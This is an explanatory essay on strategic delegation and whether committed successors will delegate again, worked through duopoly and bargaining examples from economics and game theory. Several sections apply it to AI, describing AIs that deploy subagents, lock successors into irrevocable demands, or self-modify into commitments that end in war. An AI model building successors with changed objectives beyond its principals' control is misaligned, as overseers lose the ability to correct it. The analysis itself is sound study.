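# Whether a committed successor will delegate again: the regress argument and what stops it

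## What it means to commit by handing over control

Strategic delegation means appointing someone to act in one's place because that person will act differently, and expecting others to adjust in response. A company's owner may hire a manager who cares more about sales than the owner does. A creditor may pass a debt to a collection agency that will ignore the debtor's pleas. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and economists have applied it to firms, trade policy and central banks. It has since entered the literature on artificial intelligence, where some researchers expect AI systems to build and deploy agents that bargain for them.

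Suppose an agent gains by handing control to a successor that holds a harder position than the agent could credibly hold itself. The successor then faces the same opponent its maker faced. If delegating helped the agent, it seems that it should help the successor too, so the successor should build a successor of its own, and so on without end.

The delegator is the agent that hands over control, the successor is the agent that takes over, and each such transfer is a handover. The counterparty is the other side in the bargaining or competition, whose response the delegator hopes to change.

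### Schelling's delegates

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) bases its account of bargaining on the paradox that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In one example, a man wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He can announce that he will go no higher, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since the buyer would still gain $3,000 at a price of $17,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore really refuse it, and the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

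An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet, and Schelling describes two ways to use one. The delegator can give the agent instructions that are hard to change, as when a board of directors authorises its buyer to spend $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Or the delegator can bring in an agent with its own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist settling a claim out of court, because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Schelling's harsher examples are an extortionist who employs thugs and sadists to collect, and a government that conspicuously gives authority to a military commander whose motives are known. In each, the delegate would carry out a threat that the delegator might not.

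He also gives a small numerical game. Column chooses left or right, and then Row chooses top or bottom. A third person makes no choices in the game but receives a payoff.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row's side plays top | Row 5, Column 3, third person 2 | Row 0, Column 2, third person 1 |
| Row's side plays bottom | Row 0, Column 4, third person 1 | Row 1, Column 5, third person 0 |

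If Row plays for himself, he answers left with top and right with bottom. Column foresees this, so she plays right and gets 5, leaving Row with 1. If Row instead irreversibly hands his move to the third person, who prefers top whatever Column does, Column gets 3 from left and 2 from right. She therefore plays left, and Row receives 5. Even if Row has to pay the third person's 2 out of his own winnings, he keeps 3 instead of 1. He gains because the third person will answer right with top, which he would not do himself.

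### A manager who does not maximise profit

John Vickers, in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in 1987, applied the idea to the theory of the firm. Vickers argued that when firms' fortunes depend on one another, those that aim for maximum profit do not necessarily earn it. In his example, a monopolist faces a possible entrant. If the entrant comes in, a profit-maximising monopolist earns more by sharing the market than by starting a price war. The entrant knows this, so it enters. But if the monopolist's manager is known to prefer a price war, the entrant stays out and the monopolist earns more.

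The same logic works between two established firms. Suppose that they sell an identical product, that each decides how many units to make without seeing the other's decision, and that each extra unit on the market lowers the price by 1. The price at which demand would vanish (the demand intercept) exceeds the cost of making a unit by 30. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, each unit earns a margin of 30 − q₁ − q₂, and the first firm's profit is

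(30 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

To maximize profit, a firm subtracts its rival's output from 30 and produces half the result. Both firms do this only when each makes 10 units. The margin is then 10 per unit, so each firm earns 100.

If only the first firm's owner appoints a manager, and that manager acts as if each unit cost 7.5 less than it does, the manager's best reply is half of 37.5 − q₂, while the rival's is still half of 30 − q₁. Both conditions hold when the manager makes 15 units and the rival makes 7.5. The margin falls to 7.5, so at true costs the first firm earns 112.5 and the rival 56.25. The manager drives the price down, but the owner still earns more than without a manager because the rival cuts its output by a quarter.

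If the manager imagines a saving of s on each unit, the first firm produces 10 + 2s/3, the rival produces 10 − s/3, and the owner's profit is 100 + 10s/3 − 2s²/9, which is highest at s = 7.5. An ordinary pay contract can make the manager act as if the saving were real. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners reward a weighted mix of profit and revenue, so managers give costs less than their full weight. In Vickers's model, the owner rewards profit and sales, and in this example a bonus of 7.5 per unit sold would be enough. If both owners appoint managers on their best terms, each firm earns 72.

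A Stackelberg leader, a firm that can fix its output before its rival chooses, would also pick 15 in this market and earn 112.5. Vickers established this equivalence in general. *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly* (Scrimitore, 2010) describes the mechanism as an "irrevocable mandate" by which the owner commits to an output before the rivals do. In the paper's linear model, the equivalence is exact only when a single firm delegates, regardless of how many non-delegating rivals it has.

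Two more of her results show where the gain comes from. When the firms' products are unrelated, the owner's best contract is plain profit maximisation, since no rival will respond. When firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, owners want managers who are less aggressive than themselves, because a high price at one firm encourages a high price at the other. The useful successor is therefore the one whose known behaviour leads the counterparty to act in the delegator's favour, which in the quantity example means a tougher one.

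### Why the counterparty must see the handover and the delegator must not undo it

A handover is observable if the counterparty can see and verify its terms before acting. It is irrevocable if the delegator cannot take it back. Schelling required both conditions in his house-buyer example, and the duopoly example shows what goes wrong when either is missing.

Suppose first that the rival cannot see the manager's contract, takes him for an ordinary profit-maximiser, and makes its usual 10 units. The manager, with his imagined saving of 7.5, responds with 13.75 units. The margin falls to 6.25, and the owner earns about 85.9, less than the 100 she would have earned without him. A secret contract only makes the firm overproduce, so an owner who expects 10 units from the rival will not write one, and the rival is right to make 10.

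Suppose instead that the rival sees everything, but the owner can dismiss the manager at the last moment. If the rival holds back to 7.5 units, the owner would rather make 11.25 units herself, for a profit of about 126.6, than let the manager make 15 and earn her 112.5. The rival can work this out too, so it ignores the appointment. Both firms return to 10 units and a profit of 100 each, and the owner gains nothing by appointing a manager she can still dismiss.

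An irrevocable commitment is hard to arrange because a contract gives somebody else the power of release without abolishing it. Schelling points out that the seller of the house could offer the third party who holds the bet a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. The commitment holds to the extent that the third party can't be reached or has his own reasons to refuse. Schelling imagines institutions that would hold such contracts as a business and depend on their reputation for never renegotiating.

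Katz (1991) gives the standard result on observability in *Game-Playing Agents*. In terms of Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), contracts that outsiders cannot see cannot serve as commitments, provided that everyone knows a contract exists that solves the usual problems of motivating an agent, and that the delegator and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The result can change when those conditions fail.

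The outcome can also change when the counterparty sees that a delegate has taken over but cannot read the delegate's contract. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates this with a simple bargain. A proposer offers either a low split, $5 for himself and $1 for the responder, or a high split with the sums reversed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays for herself accepts $1, so the proposer offers the low split. She could instead hire a delegate who earns a fee only by refusing the low split or accepting the high one. A proposer who can read that contract offers the high split, and the responder gains as long as the delegate costs her less than $4.

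If the proposer sees the delegate but not the contract, two outcomes are possible. He may assume that the delegate is as soft as the responder and offer $1, in which case hiring is pointless and the responder does not hire. Or he may reason that nobody would pay a delegate to accept a dollar she could have accepted herself, conclude that the contract must be tough, and give way. Koçkesen and Ok find the second more reasonable, since hiring takes money and deliberation and so seldom happens by mistake. Their argument assumes that the responder and her delegate do not renegotiate once play has begun, so the contract must be irrevocable even when it is hidden.

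### Fixed policies and agents with objectives

So far "successor" has covered two very different things. One is a fixed policy, a rule that another person or a machine will carry out. The other is an agent with an objective, which works out for itself what to do. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a game-theoretic paper on commitment devices, treats an agent of the first kind, one under irreversible instructions to play a certain strategy, as a device that commits the player to that strategy.

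In the duopoly, the owner could replace the manager with a sealed machine that always makes 15 units, and the rival would still settle on 7.5. The machine and the manager behave differently once something departs from the plan. If the rival makes 10 units instead, the machine still makes 15, while the manager cuts back to 13.75 because his pay depends on how much he can sell and at what price.

This flexibility is one reason to prefer an agent. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how future AI systems might bind themselves, Leskelä notes that a simple automatic mechanism can be easy for outsiders to understand but copes badly with unforeseen events and cannot express complicated agreements. Her example is the system that the Soviet Union presumably built to launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings alone. Its makers hardly mentioned it to outsiders,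 which defeated much of its purpose.

The regress can continue only if the successor has both an objective and the power to appoint someone else. A machine set to make 15 units has no objective, so it has no reason to delegate again and the chain ends there. The manager wants to maximize profit plus 7.5 for every unit sold, and some other arrangement might bring him more of it. If he can also appoint a manager of his own, he faces the same kind of choice the owner faced. If he cannot appoint anyone, he may want a tougher successor but still has to do the job himself. The distinction can be less clear with human agents, since a messenger who carries a final offer has wishes of his own. But if he can neither change the offer nor pass the job on, his wishes have no effect on the bargain.

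### The question for AI systems

Writers on conflict between AI systems have adopted both kinds of successor. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches such conflicts, describes hypothetical AIs that commit themselves by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions. It also describes AIs that lock a successor into a bargaining demand. DiGiovanni warns that two of these AIs might each lock in a claim to 60% of the same resource. A successor that can only repeat the demand is a fixed policy, however intelligent its maker.

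An AI that builds a capable successor with a changed objective is closer to the owner who hires a manager, and observability is then a serious problem. Leskelä warns that if the new agent is as complex internally as its maker and differs mainly in its incentives, its commitments may be no easier to verify than its maker's. She suggests training the delegate for a single negotiation, in a process the other side can watch, but she doubts that a negotiation can be cleanly separated from the enforcement that follows.

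DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* comes closest to the regress. Its two AIs, Alice and Bob, have a period before bargaining begins in which each may bind itself, look for information about the other's commitments, or prepare in other ways. Alice can bind herself by delegating all her remaining moves in that period to a successor, perhaps one with a surrogate goal, which is a goal added so that threats target it instead of what Alice cares about. Those moves include making further commitments, and delegating is one way to commit, so the successor can also delegate unless Alice rules it out.

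## The regress argument when only one side delegates

If nobody rules out further delegation, the regress argument has five premises.

1. An agent can do better, by its own objective, by handing control to a successor with a different objective than by acting itself, provided that the handover is observable and irrevocable.
2. When the successor takes over, the counterparty has not yet acted, so the successor stands where its maker stood.
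3. The successor can also make an observable and irrevocable handover.
4. Whatever made a tougher successor worth having for the first delegator makes a still tougher one worth having for the successor.
5. An agent that can do better by a handover makes it.

It follows that the successor re-delegates, that its own successor does the same, and that nobody ever gets round to acting.

The first premise is the standard finding about strategic delegation, and the fourth turns a single handover into a series. Kelsey and Milne (2006), in *Imperfect Competition and Corporate Governance*, defend a version of the fourth premise for firms whose rivals cut back when the firm expands. The people who control such a firm gain by making it more aggressive than they would be themselves, whatever else they want, as long as they give some weight to profit.

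An early use of the regress argument was to refute marketing researchers' suggestion that manufacturers sell through independent middlemen partly to commit themselves against competitors. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* showed that if competitors can see every agreement, the models behind this suggestion have only one equilibrium, in which every distribution channel has infinitely many levels of delegation. Real channels don't have infinitely many levels, so the paper rejected the assumption that competitors can see the agreements and concluded that middlemen must exist for other reasons. All sides delegate in those models. When only one side does, the chain of delegation is easier to follow and is finite.

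### Three questions about the second handover

The regress argument conflates three questions: whether the successor gains, by its own objective, from delegating again, whether its maker wants it to, and whether it will. Each question has a different answer in the duopoly example.

As before, the rival maximises profit and has no manager, so it makes half of 30 − q units when it expects the first firm to make q. The margin on each unit is then (30 − q)/2. To an agent that imagines a saving of s on every unit, an output of q is worth

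q × (30 + 2s − q)/2

once the rival's response is counted. This is highest at q = 15 + s. But if the agent sets output itself, at the same moment as the rival, it makes only 10 + 2s/3. It takes the rival's output as given at that point, and so it ignores the retreat that a larger output would have caused had the rival known of it in advance. A visible successor can bring about that retreat.

The owner imagines no saving. She would like the firm to make 15 units but would make only 10 if she chose the output herself, so she appoints a manager with an imagined saving of 7.5. The manager would like the firm to make 22.5 units but will make only 15 himself. For an agent with an imagined saving of s, the gap between the output it wants and the output it would choose is 5 + s/3, so the gap grows as agents get tougher. A tougher agent sells more units, so it gains more from the rise in price each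 time the rival cuts its output by a unit.

Suppose the manager can appoint a sub-manager. A sub-manager with an imagined saving of 18.75 per unit will make 22.5 units, and the rival will make 3.75. The true margin falls to 3.75 per unit. The manager's objective adds 7.5 to that margin, so he values the result at 11.25 × 22.5, or about 253.1, compared with 15 × 15 = 225 if he does the job himself. At true costs, however, the owner earns 3.75 × 22.5, or about 84.4. She would have earned 112.5 if the manager had kept the job and 100 if she had never appointed him.

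So the manager gains and the owner loses. Whether the second handover happens depends on the manager's powers and on what the owner did earlier to limit them. The owner's success with the first handover does not affect whether the second one happens.

The sub-manager can delegate in turn. By the formula it would want to produce 33.75 units, but the rival stops producing once the first firm makes 30, and any output beyond that lowers the price without further reducing the rival's output. The sub-manager therefore chooses 30, which requires a successor that imagines a saving of 30 on each unit. This raises the sub-manager's payoff, measured by its own objective, from about 506.3 to 562.5. The price now equals the cost of production, so the owner earns nothing.

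| Handovers | Imagined saving of the agent that acts | First firm's output | Rival's output | Owner's profit | Gain to the latest delegator, by its own objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 1 | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 112.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 18.75 | 22.5 | 3.75 | 84.4 | 28.1 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 56.3 |

The chain stops at the third successor, which has the market to itself. With an imagined saving of 30, the output that best meets its objective in an empty market is exactly 30 units. Because there is no rival left to influence, it would gain nothing, by its own objective, from building a successor with a different one. It is therefore self-endorsing, and the fourth premise fails, though too late to help the owner.

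The table assumes that every delegator expects its successor to do the job itself. This assumption matters for the manager as well as the owner. If the sub-manager also delegates, the manager ends up with 30 units at a margin of zero, worth 7.5 × 30 = 225 under his objective. He would have had the same by setting output himself, so delegating was worthwhile for him only if he believed the sub-manager would not delegate too.

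### A firm that keeps changing its constitution

Kelsey and Milne reach the same outcome with a different model. Instead of a hired manager, their firm has a control group, made up of the people who influence its decisions. In their duopoly this group has two members, a shareholder who cares only about profit and a customer who owns no shares and cares only about the price. The firm's constitution fixes how much weight the customer gets. More weight makes the firm produce more, which affects the rival just as a larger imagined saving does.

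A profit-maximising firm gains by giving the customer some influence, because the rival then produces less. But the enlarged control group now decides, and under its mixed objective it would gain by giving the customer still more. Kelsey and Milne look for a constitution that the firm would have no strategic reason to change, judged by the objective that constitution sets. If the firm may not run at a loss, they find only one, under which the firm supplies the whole market at cost and the rival produces nothing. With the numbers used here, the firm produces 30 units and the imagined saving is 30.

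Kelsey and Milne compare this to the Coase conjecture, which concerns a monopolist selling a durable good. After selling to the buyers willing to pay the most, the monopolist is tempted to cut the price for the rest. Buyers foresee the cut and wait for it, so a monopolist who cannot commit to holding the price loses most of its monopoly advantage. In Kelsey and Milne's case, the commitment concerns who will be in charge. A firm that cannot bind itself against amending its constitution again loses all its market power in the limit.

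The chain of managers ended after three steps, but this one ends only "in the limit". With the duopoly's figures in Kelsey and Milne's model, each control group wants a constitution that closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 30. The imagined saving goes from 0 to 7.5, then to about 13.1 and 17.3. The shareholder's profit rises from 100 to 112.5, then falls to 105.5 and 91, and it keeps falling towards zero without reaching it in any finite number of steps. The customer's influence works more slowly than the manager's because a manager with a bonus on sales counts each extra unit in full, while the customer cares about the price. When the first firm makes one more unit, the rival makes half a unit less, so the price falls by only half as much as it otherwise would.

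In this version, the shareholder still has 105.5 after two changes, compared with the original 100, and falls below 100 only at the third. The damage from an unforeseen handover therefore depends on what the successor cares about, even when the chain leads toward the same end point.

Kelsey and Milne admit that it may sound implausible for customers to take over a firm through repeated rounds of delegation. They point to General Motors, which bought its supplier Fisher Body in several stages, and to American farmers who bought the firms that supplied them. These cases are weak evidence for the mechanism, because neither shows a control group giving up influence to make a rival retreat. A buyer may take over a supplier in stages for many reasons, and Kelsey and Milne themselves attribute the rapid spread of farmers' grain elevators across the Midwest between 1903 and 1913 to farmers' efforts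 to escape monopoly prices.

They also raise the possibility that the original owner might sell influence instead of giving it away, which would change the answer to the second question, whether the maker wants the chain to continue. In the duopoly, consumers as a whole gain 250 when total output rises from 20 to 30 units, while the owner loses 100. If consumers could act together, they could pay her more than she loses, and she would welcome every step. Kelsey and Milne suggest that how often this happens depends on the cost of organising. A grain elevator's customers are few, live near one another and want much the same thing, whereas Microsoft's customers are too many and too varied to buy it out.

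### An owner who sees the next handover coming

The owner's losses in the table come from appointing a manager suited to one handover when there would be two or three. Suppose she knows there will be exactly two, her own and the manager's, and that she cannot forbid the second.

The owner can work backwards from the manager's choice. A manager with an imagined saving of s will choose a sub-manager who makes 15 + s units. The owner wants 15 units, so she should choose a manager with s = 0, who shares her objective. That manager will appoint the sub-manager she would have chosen herself, one with an imagined saving of 7.5. The sub-manager makes 15 units, the rival makes 7.5, and the owner earns 112.5.

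The same reasoning applies to any known number of handovers. If there are ten, the owner appoints someone who shares her objective, who appoints another such person, and so on until the ninth appointee, who makes the only handover that changes the objective. The endless channels in *On Credible Delegation* have no counterpart here, since the owner is no better off with ten links than with one. Similarly, when both firms delegate repeatedly, the objective that each firm's first delegator passes on gets closer to true profit as the chains get longer, according to *Limit theorems for recursive delegation equilibria* (2022).

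Foreseen links do no harm because the rival responds only to the output it expects from the first firm, however many people stand between the owner and the person who sets that output. If the first firm will make q units, the owner earns q × (30 − q)/2, which is at most 112.5. One well-chosen distortion achieves this maximum, so further links cannot raise it. Unforeseen links are ruinous because each one adds a new distortion to the last. The manager chose his sub-manager to suit a man who already imagined a saving of 7.5, and the sub-manager chose its successor to suit an agent who imagined 18.75, so by the second handover the owner's interest in making 15 units no longer affected the choice.

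The owner loses less by wrongly expecting her manager to re-delegate than by wrongly expecting him not to. If she appoints a manager who shares her objective, expecting him to appoint someone tougher, but he has no power to do so, he makes 10 units and she earns 100, which is 12.5 less than she could have earned. If she appoints the tougher manager herself, expecting him to do the job, and he re-delegates once, she earns 84.4, a loss of 28.1. If there is an unexpected third handover, she loses all 112.5. An owner who is unsure whether her manager can re-delegate should therefore lean towards one who shares her objective and leave the choice to him, provided that he will know more about his powers than she does.

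The solution requires a last handover that everyone can identify. Somebody has to know when to appoint the 7.5 manager, and that this manager will then have to act. If every successor can appoint another, a manager with the owner's objective faces the same problem she did.

### Refusing the first transfer of power

Kelsey and Milne mention that a far-sighted owner who cannot prevent further rounds of delegation may refuse to allow the first. Appointing the 7.5 manager would be worth 112.5 if he kept control, but if she expects his appointment to end with 30 units and a profit of zero, she does better to run the firm herself and take 100.

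Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, give a general account of this kind of refusal. They study political change in which today's decision determines who will decide tomorrow. In their leading example, the elite in an absolute monarchy would be better off under a constitutional monarchy, because a more secure middle class would invest more and pay more tax. But a constitutional monarchy would also give the middle class enough power to bring in democracy, which the middle class likes best and the elite likes least. An elite that cares enough about the future therefore keeps the absolute monarchy, although both groups would prefer a lasting constitutional monarchy.

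Whether the elite accepts the transfer depends on its patience. Suppose that it receives the owner's payoffs every year, which are 100 under absolute monarchy, 112.5 under a constitutional monarchy that lasts only one year, and nothing once democracy arrives. It would accept only if it valued each year at less than a ninth of the year before, so almost any ruler would refuse. If democracy were only slightly worse for the elite than absolute monarchy, or if it took decades to arrive, many rulers would accept.

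Their analysis also shows that a limit on later change can make an earlier change possible. If something reliably stopped the middle class from moving on to democracy, the elite would give up absolute rule at once. Likewise, an owner who could reliably forbid re-delegation would appoint the 7.5 manager. The freedom to re-delegate can therefore hurt a potential successor, since it may keep the owner from appointing them.

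Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also find that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives its rulers would prefer are unstable. The first manager in the duopoly is a borderline case. He would like a sub-manager who makes 22.5 units and does not delegate further. If he expects delegation to continue until output reaches 30, he gains nothing by appointing one and may as well make 15 units himself. The owner would then earn 112.5, but this protection is weak because the manager is indifferent between the two choices. In Kelsey and Milne's version, the preference is clear. The first enlarged control group counts profit plus 7.5 for every unit by which the price falls. Measured from the price without delegation, its own constitution is worth about 131.3 to it. The next constitution would be worth 138.3 if it lasted, but the end of the process is worth only 75.

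Their result therefore depends on control groups that judge each change as though it would be the last. A group that expected the whole series to follow would refuse to start it, just as the original owner might. The fifth premise relies on the inference that a successor will hand over because it would gain if the next one acted, and that inference fails if groups look ahead in this way. Looking ahead still doesn't determine exactly where the chain stops, because a group that expects a later one to refuse may find it safe to make one more change itself.

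### Binding the successor as well as oneself

The owner faces this choice only because she can bind herself not to take control back but cannot bind the manager not to pass it on. This needs explaining, because a device strong enough to bind her might seem strong enough to bind the manager too.

Economists have had a similar argument about central banks. A government may be tempted to create surprise inflation after promising not to, so some economists proposed giving the central bank a contract that penalises it for inflation. McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that such contracts "merely relocate" the temptation, since the government now has to be trusted to enforce the contract. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, examined this objection in a model where a government can bind itself to a delegate just as firmly as to a particular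 policy. He found that McCallum is right under some conditions but that delegation improves commitment under others.

McCallum's objection undermines the regress at its first step. If a delegator could revoke the appointment, she would gain nothing from it, as in the duopoly, and no chain of delegation would begin. How she makes the handover irrevocable affects whether she can also limit it.

If the owner relies on a contract that a court will enforce, it can bar her from dismissing the manager and bar him from appointing a replacement. The second clause is no harder to enforce than the first. But as Katz pointed out, the parties can rewrite a contract in secret. Once the rival has cut back, the firm would earn about 14.1 more by making 11.25 units instead of 15. The manager's bonus is only a transfer from the owner to him, so they can agree to cut output and share the gain.

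Kelsey and Milne reply that this does not apply when the people in control actually want a larger output. If each unit is worth an extra 7.5 to the successor, as a lower price is to a customer, the successor would lose about 28.1 by making 3.75 fewer units. That is twice what the firm would gain in profit, so the owner could not afford a side payment large enough to persuade the successor. A successor who wants the larger output is therefore a firmer commitment than one who is only paid to act that way.

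But the owner can no longer use money to steer such a successor, and if she has sold the firm to it, she has no say in whom it appoints. The handover that best survives renegotiation is therefore the one most exposed to the regress. A delegator who wants a commitment that survives renegotiation, without further delegation, has to give up the decision about output for good but keep the decision about who may make it next. Kelsey and Milne observe that companies do something like this. Managers usually set prices and output, while shareholders must approve mergers and takeovers.

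In the duopoly, a veto over appointments would restore the owner's profit of 112.5, and the manager would have reason to expect her to use it, because the sub-manager costs her 28.1. But the veto would have to cover more than appointments, because the manager could make the rival cut its output by the same amount by signing a public, binding contract to deliver 22.5 units. The contract would be a fixed policy, with nobody left to delegate again, so the chain would end there and the owner would earn 84.4.

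## When the successor meets new counterparties

The second premise of the regress argument, that the successor is in the same position as its maker, held in the duopoly because owner and manager faced the same rival. But a successor that nobody can call back may outlast the dispute it was made for. A collection agency hired to frighten one debtor, for example, goes on to deal with others, some of whom may have made commitments of their own by then. Against new counterparties, the successor may want a different commitment from the one its maker chose, or none.

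### A demand for 60 out of 100

Suppose two agents have to divide a pie worth 100. Flexible agents take the best deal they can get, and two of them split the pie evenly. The only available commitment is to demand 60. A flexible agent that meets a successor locked into this demand takes the remaining 40, since refusing would leave it with nothing. If two locked agents meet, their demands add up to 120 and both get nothing.

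A delegator facing one flexible counterparty gains 10 by appointing a locked successor. Suppose the successor then meets new counterparties at random, and a share p of them are also locked into demanding 60. The successor gets 60 from the flexible ones and nothing from the rest, an average of 60(1 − p). A flexible agent in its place would average 50(1 − p) + 40p, or 50 − 10p. The locked successor does better only when p is below 0.2.

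| Share of counterparties locked in | Locked successor's average | Flexible agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 42 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 45 |

The chain stops after one handover whether p is above or below 0.2. When p is above 0.2, the successor would do better by handing over to a softer agent, not the tougher one the regress argument implies. But it can't do this because its demand is irrevocable, which is what made the demand credible. When p is below 0.2, the successor already holds the best commitment available and would gain nothing from a second handover.

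This assumes that the successor cares about how much it gets and that something external, such as a contract, holds it to its demand. If the successor really considered 50 worse than nothing, its maker would regret appointing it, but the successor itself would not want a replacement willing to accept less, even if half its counterparties were committed to their own demands.

The share of locked counterparties, p, also depends on what other delegators do. While p is below 0.2, anyone with a flexible agent can gain by replacing it with a locked one, so p tends to rise. At 0.2 that gain disappears, and everyone averages 48 instead of the 50 they would get if nobody were locked in. The average is 2 lower because in 4% of meetings both agents are locked and destroy the whole pie.

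If delegators commit before they know what others have done, p can go well above 0.2. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries about this with advanced AI systems. An AI that expects others to give way to existing commitments has a reason to commit early, before it has learned much about them. In his example, two AIs modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they judge bullying by slightly different standards of fair division. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war. Kokotajlo does not claim that this is the likely outcome, only that it is serious enough to deserve more thought.

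### Commitments that suit more opponents

A successor might avoid such trouble if its maker chose a more moderate demand. Ellingsen (1997) studied which demands would survive in a population of bargainers who can recognise one another's strategies, in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*. "Obstinate" bargainers make the same demand of everyone, while others adapt to whomever they meet. Strategies that earn more become more common. When the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate bargainers who insist on at least half, and the only stable outcome is an equal split.

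For example, suppose agents are dividing a pie of 100, and more than half the population is locked into demanding 50 while everyone else is flexible. An agent that demands more than 50 gets nothing from the first group. Even if it took the whole pie from every flexible agent it met, it would average less than 50. A successor locked into 50 never comes into conflict in this population, so it has no reason to want a replacement. But it also earns no more than a flexible agent would, so its maker had little reason to appoint it.

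Because the two earn the same, nothing keeps the flexible share below half. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated 100 agents who bargained for 50,000 rounds, copied successful strategies and occasionally switched at random. The population quickly settled on equal demands when every agent had to be obstinate, but went through repeated periods of disagreement and unequal demands when agents could also be flexible. The payoffs suggest that this happens because greedy demands become profitable once random changes push the flexible share high enough. A permanent commitment can therefore suit the population when a delegator makes it but stop suiting it later.

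Ellingsen also found that if the environment is noisy enough, flexible agents coexist with greedy obstinate ones and some bargains fail. In Heifetz and Segev (2004), *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, toughness varies by degree and opponents can see it. For an important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough. But in the two-stage bargaining game in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003), tough behaviour persists even though it may waste almost all of the surplus, leaving little for its holders as a group.

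### Distorted objectives in almost every game

The bargainers above differ in their demands or their toughness. Economists have also used the indirect evolutionary approach to study more generally which objectives survive. In this approach, individuals pursue an objective that may differ from their true payoff, but only the true payoff determines how fast their type spreads. The distorted objective plays the same role as the manager's imagined saving.

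Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that opponents meet at random, see each other's objectives and choose actions that can vary continuously, such as quantities. They consider families of distortions whose strength can be adjusted in either direction from zero, or no distortion. In almost every game and for almost every such family, some distortion gives a player a higher true payoff against an undistorted opponent, and evolution does not lead the population to maximise its true payoffs. "Almost every" is used in a technical sense, much as almost every point on a line is not a whole number.

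The duopoly shows how the proof works. If a manager imagines a saving of just 0.3 per unit, the firm makes 10.2 units instead of 10. Because 10 was the best reply to a rival making 10, this small increase alone would barely reduce the owner's profit. But the rival responds by cutting its output by 0.1, which raises the margin on every unit and is worth about 1 to the owner, so her profit rises from 100 to 100.98. More generally, a small distortion has a negligible direct cost but usually changes the opponent's behavior enough to matter.

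Heifetz and colleagues point out that hiring a delegate with different preferences is beneficial in almost every strategic interaction. This strengthens the first premise of the regress argument. It can also strengthen the fourth, because the proof does not require the starting objective to be true profit. If the manager's own objective is treated as the payoff, he too will usually gain from some further distortion. The third successor in the duopoly is an exception. The proof requires that both sides can still adjust their actions slightly in either direction, but this successor's rival has already stopped producing and cannot cut output further.

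The theorem does not, however, fix the direction of the distortion, so the successor's best replacement may be softer than itself.

### From rivals to partners

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, calculate which distortion wins in a market like the duopoly. Their formula covers products that are close but not perfect substitutes. In the limit of identical products, the best imagined saving is 7.5 against an undistorted rival, as before, but only 6 once the whole population has evolved. Dufwenberg and Güth (1997), in *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation*, also reach 6 for identical products when the cost of each extra unit is constant.

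A manager built for an undistorted rival is thus slightly too tough for the evolved population. The owner loses little, earning 71.5 with him instead of 72 with the ideal manager. The manager still wants a tougher successor. Against a rival with an imagined saving of 6, he would make 13 units himself but would like a sub-manager who makes 19.5. The regress therefore continues when the new rival is of much the same kind. Mismatched demands for the pie did far more damage because they led to no deal.

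The direction can reverse when the successor moves from rivals to partners, whose efforts help each other. Heifetz and colleagues consider players who care about the other side's payoff as well as their own. If each unit of one player's activity lowers the other's return per unit by 0.25, the population becomes spiteful and gives the other side's payoff a weight of −1/9. If each unit raises the return by 0.25, the population becomes altruistic, with a weight of +1/7.

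If a successor built with the spiteful weight of −1/9 were matched with an undistorted partner, it would gain, by its own objective, from handing over to an agent that did more, because the partner would respond by doing more too. Its ideal replacement would give the partner's payoff a weight of about +0.01, so the second handover would almost undo the first. The original delegator would also gain from the second handover, whereas the duopoly's owner lost from her manager's.

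Some distortions need less correction when the counterparty changes. If players misjudge their own returns instead of caring about each other's, the population becomes slightly overconfident in both of these settings. An overconfident agent does more than an unbiased one, which leads a rival to do less and a partner to do more. A delegator who doesn't know whom its successor will meet therefore has a reason to prefer overconfidence to spite, even if both would work equally well against the first opponent.

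### When new opponents cannot see the objective

The successor's first counterparty may have inspected its objective carefully, while later ones know little about it. Heifetz and colleagues also calculate the case where only some opponents can see the objective and the rest know only how common each type is. In the duopoly, the evolved saving falls from 6 to about 3.2 when half the opponents cannot see the objective, and to about 0.7 when nine in ten cannot. If nobody can see it, the distortion disappears. A successor dealing with counterparties who know little about it would often prefer an agent whose objective is closer to the original delegator's.

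Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), examine the same issue for games with a finite number of actions. They match players at random from one population and allow any preferences over outcomes, not just a chosen family of distortions. If opponents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that it gives players the highest payoff they could get by all behaving alike. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with true payoffs, and every strict equilibrium, in which anyone who departs alone does worse, is stable.

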